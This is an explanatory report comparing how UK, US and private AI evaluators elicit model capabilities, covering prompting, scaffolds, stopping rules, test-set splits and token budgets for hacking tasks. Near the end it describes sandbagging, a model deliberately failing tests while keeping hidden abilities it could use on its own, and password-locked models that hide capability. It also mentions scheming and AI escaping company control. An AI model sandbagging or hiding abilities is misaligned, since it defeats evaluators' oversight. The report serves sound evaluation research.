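# How the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and the US institute elicit AI capabilities: a comparison

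## Capability elicitation and the organisations that practise it

Capability elicitation means using prompts, tools, supporting software, larger computing budgets or further training to draw out what a trained AI model can do, so that an evaluator can measure it. AI companies and outside bodies do this as part of testing whether the most advanced models could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or could act for long stretches without human oversight. The outside bodies include two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Developers and officials use the results when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the results depend heavily on how much effort the tester put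 into elicitation.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a computer system and find a hidden string of text, the flag. The evaluator describes the system and allows one short reply, and the model fails. The evaluator then gives the same model a command line, lets it process far more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and allows ten attempts. The model finds the flag on the fourth. The model itself hasn't changed, so the first score was low because the test was weak, but a model with no hacking ability would have got the same score.

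When AISI and Irregular each ran models on a set of private hacking tasks, allowing more computing substantially raised the success of older and newer models alike, and the newer models made better use of it. AISI's researchers have since criticised reducing an agent's ability to a single number, because that hides how much computing the agent was allowed to use.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could show with more or better elicitation. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because that would require knowing the most the model can do. Evaluators can only try harder to elicit capabilities and see whether the score rises. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come near what a well-motivated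 actor could get out of a model.

Evaluators can also overestimate a model, which happens when they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. To prevent this, AISI follows the usual machine learning practice of keeping one set of tasks for development and another for the test.

### The techniques and what they are worth

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main methods that do not change the model itself. Prompting takes the least effort: the evaluator words the request so that the model plans ahead or breaks the task into parts. The evaluator can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. Another method is to have the model produce many answers and keep the best. This works well when a right answer is easy to recognise, such as the hidden flag in a hacking challenge, but it overstates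 the model's capability when a real user could not have told the good answer from the bad ones. A scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, keeps its history and runs it in a loop, so that it can act, look at the result and try again. In a multi-agent set-up, several copies of the model criticise one another's work or debate to reach a better answer.

The older AISI text adds fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, such as questions and answers from the field being tested. Unlike prompting, this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The text also mentions finding the settings at which a model performs best and getting round the safeguards that make it refuse, since a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it.

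AISI states in its protocol that, according to research, elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to make the model. AISI does not name a study, but the figures probably come from a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which has the same headline figures.

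They measured every technique on a common scale, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is the estimated factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a model's benchmark score as much without the technique as the technique does. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken roughly twenty times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain from the tools was more than 20.

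| Technique | Case surveyed by Davidson and colleagues | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a few solved examples | A language-understanding benchmark | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | None | 10 times higher |
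| Tools | Toolformer, on facts and mathematics | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Best of several answers | A second model picks from 100 solutions to a mathematics problem | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Scaffold | An agent on short programming problems | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

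Most of the techniques had estimated gains above five times, and some above twenty. Many of these figures, including Toolformer's, are lower bounds, so AISI's phrase "between five and twenty times" presents two lower bounds as a range. The figures may also overstate the benefit of elicitation. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results rather than running experiments, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrow, since a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. The models are old too, and current reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so their starting scores already include part of what prompting once added. The figure is good evidence that elicitation can matter as much as a substantial increase in the size of a training run, but it does not justify adjusting a particular score upwards.

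Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, so many people who could never train such a model themselves could still fine-tune one. An evaluator who skips a technique that needs so little compute may therefore miss a capability that an attacker will find.

### The organisations

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is a government directorate that belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. AISI says it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for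 AI* (2026) promised a further £120 million in October. It tests whether models can help with cyber attacks and with chemical and biological weapons, act autonomously and influence people, and how strong their safeguards are. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on companies' goodwill for early access to models.

CAISI is far smaller. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, and was called the US AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. Congress allocated it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in June would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, which the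 bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called insufficient. The centre's main fields of testing include cybersecurity and biosecurity.

An Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reports that the US institute has about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. It has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The published work that outsiders can compare with AISI's appeared under its older names.

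METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that grew out of the Alignment Research Center. It focuses on autonomy, meaning how long and how difficult a task a model can complete by itself, and whether AI systems inside a company could escape the company's control. METR lists fifteen reports on models, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It produced twelve in partnership with developers and the other three, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts model access and free tokens from the companies it examines.

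Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and it generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Apollo says it started in May 2023 (Apollo Research, 2024). It was first funded by philanthropy and commercial contracts, and it operated under a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that houses a younger project). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, because it doubted that a nonprofit could grow fast enough to meet demand (Apollo Research, 2026).

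Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Much of its testing therefore concerns what a model tends to do, whereas the other organisations mostly test what a model can do. According to *Apollo Update May 2026*, evaluating current models is now the organisation's second priority, behind research into whether and how scheming will arise in future models.

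Irregular, known until 2025 as Pattern Labs, is a venture-backed security company that specialises in offensive cyber capabilities. There is less public information about its elicitation work than about that of the other organisations. The clearest overlap between its practice and a government tester's is in the experiments with larger budgets that it and AISI ran.

AISI and CAISI also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Apollo, though a private tester, took part in the network's San Francisco meeting in November 2024, according to Apollo's *18-month update* (2024). Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, also write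 their tests in the same open-source framework, Inspect, which AISI built.

### Three purposes of elicitation

How hard to push a model depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so shared software does not settle it. An evaluator may want to find the most a model can do, compare models fairly, or predict what will happen in ordinary use. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of CAISI, lists unsolved measurement problems that touch on all three aims. They include how to tell best-case performance from average reliability, how a test that compares several models should differ from a test of one, and how well results from before release predict effects afterwards. Keller, Steed and Bergman also complain that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured.

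To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators should use whatever elicitation methods work, even if one model gets more help than another. A state-backed hacking group would tune its prompts to the particular model and pay for long runs, so the evaluator should do the same. AISI aims to scale its effort to the risk, with more specialised elicitation where the concern is a skilled and well-funded attacker. The result is still a lower bound, since someone may find a better method. AISI also sees a use for this work in forecasting, because what today's model can do only with elaborate support may indicate what a later one will do without it.

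If one model gets a week of careful prompt design and another gets an afternoon, the difference in their scores may only reflect the difference in effort, so evaluators who compare models keep the conditions the same. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate, from February 2026, that the length of hacking task frontier models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need. It limited every model in that trend to 2.5 million tokens. The limit makes the models comparable, but the trend doesn't show how well any of them could perform without it.

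Testing all models under equal conditions is not always fair, however. AISI and Irregular found that newer models make better use of large budgets than older models do, so a low common limit holds back the newest models most and can make progress look slower than it is. In its early text, AISI left open how much effort to spend on tailoring elicitation to each model, given the time available and the harm to comparability.

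To predict ordinary use, evaluators need to match their elicitation to the user, and extra effort can make the measurement worse. When the concern is misuse by novices, AISI advises using a novice's prompts, perhaps taken from recorded conversations. A more direct method is to observe people using AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to find out how much access to AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges. An expert's scaffold would not have suited this trial, because the attackers it was meant to represent would not have had one.

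## How much effort counts as enough

An evaluator can always try one more prompt, so evaluators need a way to decide when to stop. METR published its approach in March 2024 and AISI in July 2025. CAISI released draft guidance in January 2026, and in July the International Network issued guidance that draws on all three.

Many of the differences arise because these organisations were writing for different readers. METR had in mind companies that promise to take precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough, so it looked for rules that an outsider could check. AISI was setting common practices for its own researchers. CAISI and the International Network address a much wider group, including companies choosing which model to buy and organisations that have never run an evaluation.

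### AISI's checklist

AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how the institute's teams run elicitation experiments. Elicitation methods are often inconsistent, and a technique that works on one model or task may fail on the next, so researchers find it hard to build on one another's results. AISI published the resulting protocol, a checklist, on 16 July 2025.

Much of the checklist is ordinary experimental discipline. A researcher first measures a baseline, the model's score before the special effort begins, to show how much the effort added. A small pilot study then helps find faults before the expensive runs start. The researcher also chooses a specific type of analysis and guards against data leakage, where information from the test tasks gets into the development work and inflates the score. Researchers use consistent formats for their results and report both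 successful and failed experiments. AISI wants failures reported so that colleagues don't repeat them, but the reports also help anyone interpreting a score, because a result from the third prompt tried is better evidence than the same result from the best of three hundred.

The remaining items concern getting a model to perform well. Researchers find and fix "egregious failures", such as an agent that never opens the file it needs because the prompt gives the wrong location. They also make sure the model uses its tools appropriately and try every prompting technique that might raise the score, including asking for step-by-step reasoning.

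The word "exhaust" is the closest AISI's summary of the checklist comes to a stopping rule, but it is a weak rule because a person can always write another prompt. The summary does not give a number of attempts, or a size of gain below which further work is pointless. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" and has set up a working group to coordinate them.

AISI also has the attacker as a guide to effort. It notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and the computing available to them for methods such as multi-agent set-ups. An evaluator with a particular attacker in mind can therefore rule some techniques in and others out. For example, a specialist's help in choosing the best of fifty answers belongs in a test where the attacker is a government laboratory,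 but not in one where the attacker is an amateur.

### METR's rival team

Evaluators want to know what a model could do if someone else put a moderate amount of further work into it, but doing that work before every test would be impractical. METR (2024) therefore proposed in its guidelines for capability elicitation that evaluators do some basic work, look at how the model still fails, and judge which failures further work would easily fix.

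Even basic elicitation takes substantial work. METR expects evaluators to fine-tune the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses tools and keeps pursuing a goal. The model also needs a command line, room to reason in writing, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators should use the one that performs best. Part of the reason for these requirements is that a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that less likely to succeed.

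METR sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "spurious" failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include a model refusing on ethical grounds, a bug cutting off part of the instructions, and an agent submitting an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR calls a failure a "tradeoff" if the fix would help on one task but hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

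These categories lead to a stopping rule. The evaluator works through a set of development tasks and fixes the most important causes of failure. The evaluator must fix all the spurious failures. Beyond that, the evaluator can stop after dealing with every major type of failure, or with the top five causes if new types keep appearing. Five is arbitrary, but a reviewer can check the records to see whether the evaluator kept to it. AISI's summary and the International Network's guidance contain no rule this definite.

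The evaluator then moves to the test tasks, which it has kept separate. Someone reads every run that fell short of the best score and writes down why. Even at this stage, only real failures count against the model. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator may fix the problem and run the task again, patch it and let the agent continue from there, or record a success.

Recording a refusal as a success takes little effort, but the model might well have failed the task after agreeing to try it. In its notes on the guidelines, METR accepts that the method will overestimate a model if evaluators call too many failures spurious, and underestimate it if some easily removed limitation never shows up as a recognisable failure. To limit evaluators' judgement, METR set conditions for calling a model's habit spurious. An attentive person with no specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct the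 habit, and GPT-4 should be able to learn to identify it. The habit should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes its task is easier than it is rather than misjudging difficulty both ways.

METR is much stricter about throwing out successes than failures. If a high score looks suspicious, the evaluator may alter and rerun the task only when there is a clear bug or when people who repeat the task find it significantly easier than before. An evaluator who thinks the model memorised an answer needs specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotation from a known solution. If exclusions and reruns have lowered the total significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. This difference makes sense where a developer tests its own model and would prefer a low score. An evaluator with no stake in the result might reasonably treat errors in both directions alike.

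In a companion document, an example protocol for testing autonomy, METR reduces all this to whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better on the test tasks. Evaluators have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that a team trying a hundred strategies would find one that brought a large gain within a week, because nobody could have predicted which strategy would work. Ideally, METR would then have a second team try to improve performance, to test the declaration.

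The scoring method in the example protocol makes it easy to see how much a few repairs can change. METR groups tasks into levels by the time a skilled person needs. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level is four times as long as the one below, up to tasks of 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total, L. The horizon in hours is then

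H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's illustrations, a hypothetical model succeeds on all the tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that. These rates sum to an L of 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If the evaluator fixes some spurious failures and success rises by 25 percentage points at both level 3 and level 4, L rises by 0.5. This multiplies the horizon by 4 to the power of 0.5, which is 2, so it doubles to about 3.4 hours.

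METR suggested in 2024 that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk (more than 0.1%) of catastrophe. A model measured at 50 minutes would pass, but it would exceed one hour if better elicitation raised its success rate at a single level by about 13 points. METR therefore has evaluators adjust the measured score for further elicitation before comparing it with any threshold, and has them declare that their safety margin is wide enough.

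METR labelled these documents version 0.1. It had not yet run a full evaluation using the method or shown experimentally that spurious and real failures are distinct groups, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month, and it designed the whole protocol for a budget of a few million dollars. Reading and classifying every failure takes a lot of labour, and more as agents' runs get longer.

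### NIST's draft and the International Network's guidance

CAISI published its draft on 30 January 2026 as NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. An automated benchmark is a set of questions or tasks scored by a program or another model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the practices are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI and at third-party evaluators. CAISI considers such benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. CAISI accepted comments until 31 March, and the International Network was still citing the initial draft in July.

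CAISI calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The term suits both readers choosing a product and readers looking for hidden dangers, so the draft begins with the evaluator's objective. A firm that wants a model for customer service and a government team worried about hacking would optimise different things and stop at different points. A later NIST draft takes the same approach. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests around their own objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

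*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, closely follows the NIST draft. Its two main parts correspond to the first two of NIST's three parts. The first covers objectives and choosing evaluations, and the second covers running them. NIST's third part covers analysis and reporting, while the network's document leaves interpreting results out of its scope.

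An evaluator following the network's advice first writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what ability it should measure. The evaluator then chooses a benchmark, checking that it isn't so easy that all the leading models score near the top, and that models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Next, the evaluator designs the procedure, weighing three principles from NIST: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use as far as practical, and the cost should be manageable.

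According to the International Network, evaluators who want comparable results should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they can give each model its own prompt when the aim is to find out what it can do.

Elicitation starts with dividing the benchmark into three sets, and the International Network refers readers to AISI's protocol for how to do this. The evaluator experiments by hand on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, reading the answers closely. The evaluator then tries out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which the evaluator does not look at until tuning is finished. The network calls failing to keep tuning and reporting separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

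For each iteration, the evaluator records what they modified, why, and how the results changed. The record also includes settings they tried and discarded, how much reasoning the model was set to do, which company's servers it ran on, and whether its safeguards were on. This lets others judge whether the final procedure tested the model fairly. Because a faulty or compressed copy of a model may perform worse than the original, the evaluator also compares early scores with those the developer reports and investigates any large discrepancy.

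The network took its definition of elicitation almost word for word from AISI, as experiments that "unlock or enhance" what a model can do after training. It then added a sentence that is not in AISI's protocol, saying that elicitation "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities", only a level relevant to what the evaluator is measuring. AISI's protocol opens with the need to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities". But AISI also uses elicitation to relate a model's abilities to the skills and resources of different attackers, so the two positions are closer than these quotations suggest. Still, the network's wording allows an evaluator with a modest objective and a complete record to follow the guidance after very little elicitation. The network says it is still an open question how far an evaluator with little money may economise.

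The document does not cover tests of agents, although the network thinks many of its practices apply to them too. For problems specific to agents, such as scaffold design, it refers readers to METR's example protocol, the NIST draft and two research papers. For tests where scaffolds and long runs matter most, a group of government institutes therefore relies partly on a version 0.1 protocol that a nonprofit wrote in 2024.

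METR and the International Network differ, however, on what evaluators may do when a model refuses questions in the final test, after tuning has finished. METR's rules let evaluators either do further work to remove the refusals and rerun those items, or count them as successes. The network also wants evaluators to read failed runs, correct faults and rerun the affected items where necessary. But it has no provision for counting a failure as a success, and adjusting prompts to overcome the refusals would be tuning on the evaluation set. METR is more worried about missing an ability, while the network is more worried about reporting a score inflated by tuning.

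### What a separate test set costs

Keeping items back for the final test makes the result more honest and less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items. The evaluator explores 4, tunes on 150 and reports the score on the other 46, which is within the network's suggested proportions. For a success rate p measured on n items, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

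If the model gets half of the 46 items right, the margin of error is 14.4 percentage points, so its true rate probably lies between about 36% and 64%. On the full 200-item benchmark, the margin would be 6.9 points and the range about 43% to 57%.

The number of test items can change a decision. In its example protocol, METR tells evaluators who need 95% confidence that a model is below a danger threshold to check the whole 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes the threshold, they either rerun the tasks until it no longer does, correcting for having chosen when to stop, or treat the model as above the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a score of 50% would clear the model if the test had 200 items but not if it had 46.

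Running the 46 items again averages out the luck of individual runs, but the evaluator still has only 46 questions, which may be easier or harder than others of their kind. A separate NIST statistical report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed items of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margins above are for the wider population. An evaluator who cares only about those 46 questions can repeat runs to make the estimate as precise as the budget allows.

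Tuning on the 150 items and reporting the score on all 200 would inflate the result, because the score would include the items used to choose the prompt. If ten prompts each give the model an even chance on every item, their scores on 150 items will still differ by luck, and the highest will be about 56% on average. Reporting that prompt's score on the same 150 items would add six points without eliciting anything. With a hundred prompts, the false gain would be about ten points. Readers can't estimate this effect without knowing how many prompts the evaluator tried, which is another reason to keep a record of discarded attempts.

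The International Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. In this example, 50 items might be plenty to show that a model misreads the instructions. Tuning on 50 items and exploring on 4 would leave 146 for the final test, and the margin would shrink to 8.1 points. To keep the original proportions and get a margin of about 7 points, the evaluator would need a benchmark of roughly 870 items. Few organisations have that many good private tasks in a field such as hacking, where a single task can take an expert hours to write, so the evaluator usually has to choose between the error from too little tuning and the error from too small a final test.

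### An attacker, a rival team or an objective

AISI measures effort against an attacker's resources, METR against what another team could quickly achieve, and CAISI against the purpose of the measurement. How well each standard works depends on what the evaluator is trying to bound.

An evaluator may want an upper bound on what people could get out of the model by prompting it, building scaffolds or training it further. The evaluator's team stands in for those people, so it has to be at least as skilled and well equipped as they are. Hiring more skilled people or buying more compute makes this bound more reliable. The evaluator may instead want an upper bound on what the model might do on its own once deployed, in situations unlike any in the test. More skilled testers help less with this, because the model may have abilities that it doesn't use when testers try to elicit them.

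AISI's comparison with the attacker is the natural one for misuse by people, but it is difficult to apply when the attackers aren't known in advance. If a company publishes a model's weights, evaluators have to include techniques that don't exist yet in "the attacker's resources", and they can only guess at those. AISI's specialists may be far better at elicitation than any criminal group on the day of the test, but two years later the same criminals could download scaffolds and training methods that nobody had at the time, and the company can't recall the model. If the company had kept the weights private, AISI could repeat the test as methods improved, and the company could restrict access.

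Another team can check the answer to METR's question if it is given the model, but all the teams may overlook the same technique. Before anyone had noticed that models do better when told to reason step by step, an honest evaluator could have declared that no known method would predictably bring a large improvement, and any rival team would have agreed. Davidson and colleagues later estimated that this technique improved performance as much as using more than nine times the training compute would. METR's safety margin is meant to cover such surprises, but a margin based on past gains may be too small for a new kind of technique. METR also doesn't require the evaluator to rule out an attacker who patiently tries a hundred strategies, which looks too lenient when the attacker is well funded.

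CAISI's standard is the most flexible and sets no minimum effort. An evaluator who wants to rank five models under equal conditions might give them all the same short prompt and modest budget, and report those conditions with the results. The ranking could be sound. But an official who took the low scores as evidence that none of the five could help a hacker would be using the test to support a claim it wasn't designed for. A clearly stated objective makes this mistake easier to notice, but it doesn't tell the evaluator how hard to work when the objective is to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities. For that, the evaluator still needs somebody to compare their effort with, either AISI's attacker or METR's rival team.

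All three have trouble with sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks but fails on purpose whenever a person asks it to. AISI's specialists, equipped like a state's hackers, would fail to elicit the ability. If the state's hackers would fail too, AISI has correctly judged the limit of what they could do with the model, but the model could still use the ability on its own initiative inside a company's systems. A rival team using known methods would also fail, so METR's declaration would be sincere but falsely reassuring. An evaluator could adopt "find any ability the model is hiding" as an objective, but that wouldn't provide a method for doing it.

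METR saw this difficulty in 2024 and suggested testing the whole elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to act less capable until it is given a password. If the procedure works, the locked and unlocked versions should get the same score. At the time, METR did not think the check needed to be a firm requirement. Fine-tuning is the usual way to get past such a lock, but it is harder to know whether it would also work on a model that hides an ability for reasons of its own.

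No amount of effort can settle whether elicitation was sufficient, so some researchers want evaluators to state their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to identify and defend the main assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate. They think many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified. METR's declaration comes closest to their proposal because it commits the evaluator to a belief that another team could later prove wrong. The records that AISI and the International Network recommend let outsiders see what the evaluator did, but an evaluator can keep them without saying whether the work was enough.

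The evaluators agree more about procedure than about how much effort is enough, and shared software has probably helped them agree on procedure. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo abandoned its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

| Question | Where the standards agree | Where they differ |
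|---|---|---|
| What should elicitation find? | A model's default performance can understate its ability. | AISI stresses the upper limit. METR wants what moderate further work could reach. The International Network accepts whatever level the objective requires. |
| What should evaluators compare their effort with? | A score alone cannot show that the effort was enough. | AISI uses an attacker's resources, METR a rival team, and CAISI the objective of the measurement. |
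| When may they stop? | Nobody has to prove that no better method exists. | METR requires repair of all spurious failures and at least the top five causes of failure. AISI tells researchers to exhaust useful prompting techniques. The International Network sets no stopping point. |
| Which tasks may they tune on? | Evaluators must keep development and final testing separate. | The International Network suggests 70–80% of items for tuning. METR suggests starting with its public tasks for development and its private ones for the test. |
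| What if the final test reveals easy failures? | Evaluators should look for faults and repair them. | METR also lets evaluators count spurious failures as successes. The International Network does not, and it forbids tuning on the evaluation set. |
| What should they write down? | Other people need to see how the evaluator reached the score. | AISI stresses negative results and the International Network every iteration. METR adds a declaration that no easy, dramatic improvement is known. |
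| Do the rules cover agents? | Many of the same practices apply to them. | METR designed its rules with agents in mind. The International Network refers evaluators to METR, NIST and academic work. |

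## Token budgets, time limits and agent scaffolds

After choosing a prompt and a set of tools, evaluators must decide how long the agent may work. They usually limit tokens, money, hours or turns (in each turn, the model writes something, such as a command, and gets back the result). Without a limit, an agent stuck on a hopeless idea could run for days at the evaluator's expense. But a limit can stop an agent that was about to succeed, most often on long tasks.

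### Why limits cut off the longest tasks first

A hacking task that takes an expert ten minutes may only require guessing one weak password. One that takes twenty hours may require mapping a network and repeatedly stealing credentials from one computer to get into the next. An agent has to take most of the same steps, and each step uses tokens. If both tasks have the same token budget, the agent can finish the short one despite several mistakes but may run out of tokens on the long one even if it makes none.

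AISI's researchers measured this for AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which came out in mid-2026. They took 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. The number of tokens rose with the time a skilled person would need, roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)^k,

where k is between 0.7 and 1.0. If k is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if k is 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. Since these were the cheapest successful runs, wasteful agents can't be the whole explanation. AISI also gives some round numbers: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Those climb faster than a k of 1 would allow, so they are only a rough guide.

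AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert time. At that rate, an agent limited to 2.5 million tokens, as in AISI's trend line, would run out on any task that takes an expert more than an hour and 40 minutes, even if the agent were skilled at hacking.

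The rate varies a lot between tasks and models, though. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes results on six hacking tasks that would each take an expert about eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

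Long runs also use up tokens faster as they go on, because the model normally rereads the whole history of the run at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and the evaluator counts all the text the model processes. After n turns, the total is

1,000 × n × (n + 1).

A budget of 2.5 million tokens then lasts about 50 turns, and one of 50 million lasts about 220. Twenty times as many tokens therefore allow only about four and a half times as many turns. A scaffold can avoid much of the extra token use by condensing the older parts of the history, which engineers call compaction. If it keeps the history below 100,000 tokens, 50 million tokens are enough for more than 500 turns.

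### The experiment with 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, low limits did little harm because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long runs. A larger budget mostly made failed runs longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, explains how AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true.

AISI and Irregular each ran a selection of their own private hacking tasks on frontier models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would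 have concluded that those tasks were too hard for the models.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters for decisions about risk, AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. Doubling the budget from 2 million tokens adds 2 million per attempt, while doubling it from 50 million adds 50 million for the same gain. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to succeed half the time. The curve has to flatten somewhere, because success rates can't exceed 100%, but evaluators can't tell in advance where.

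Individual runs were cheap. An average run at AISI's limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most of the hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 a run, an evaluator could make ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks for $10,000. AISI points out that costs add up over many tasks and repeats, but money alone is a poor reason for an institute with its funding to limit runs to a few million tokens.

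The researchers made enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to give precise rates, and they tested only hacking. They also couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so at least part of the improvement must have come from the models.

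### Choosing a budget by cost per success

To help evaluators choose a token budget, Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the budget is very low, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget rises and more attempts succeed. Eventually it rises again, because most of the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or that couldn't solve the task with any budget. AISI and Irregular both found curves of this shape on their difficult tasks, and AISI recommends looking for the lowest point.

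Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at a hard task under each of three spending limits, with these results:

| Limit per attempt | Successes in 20 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| $10 | 8 | $160 | $20 |
| $50 | 10 | $600 | $60 |

The lowest point is at $10. An attacker who can try as often as they like would choose this limit, since two or three short attempts will usually be enough and will cost about $20 in total. But if a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the attacker may have only one chance. They would then choose the $50 limit, because it raises the chance of success from 40% to 50%. An evaluator who tested only at the $10 limit would underestimate that attacker.

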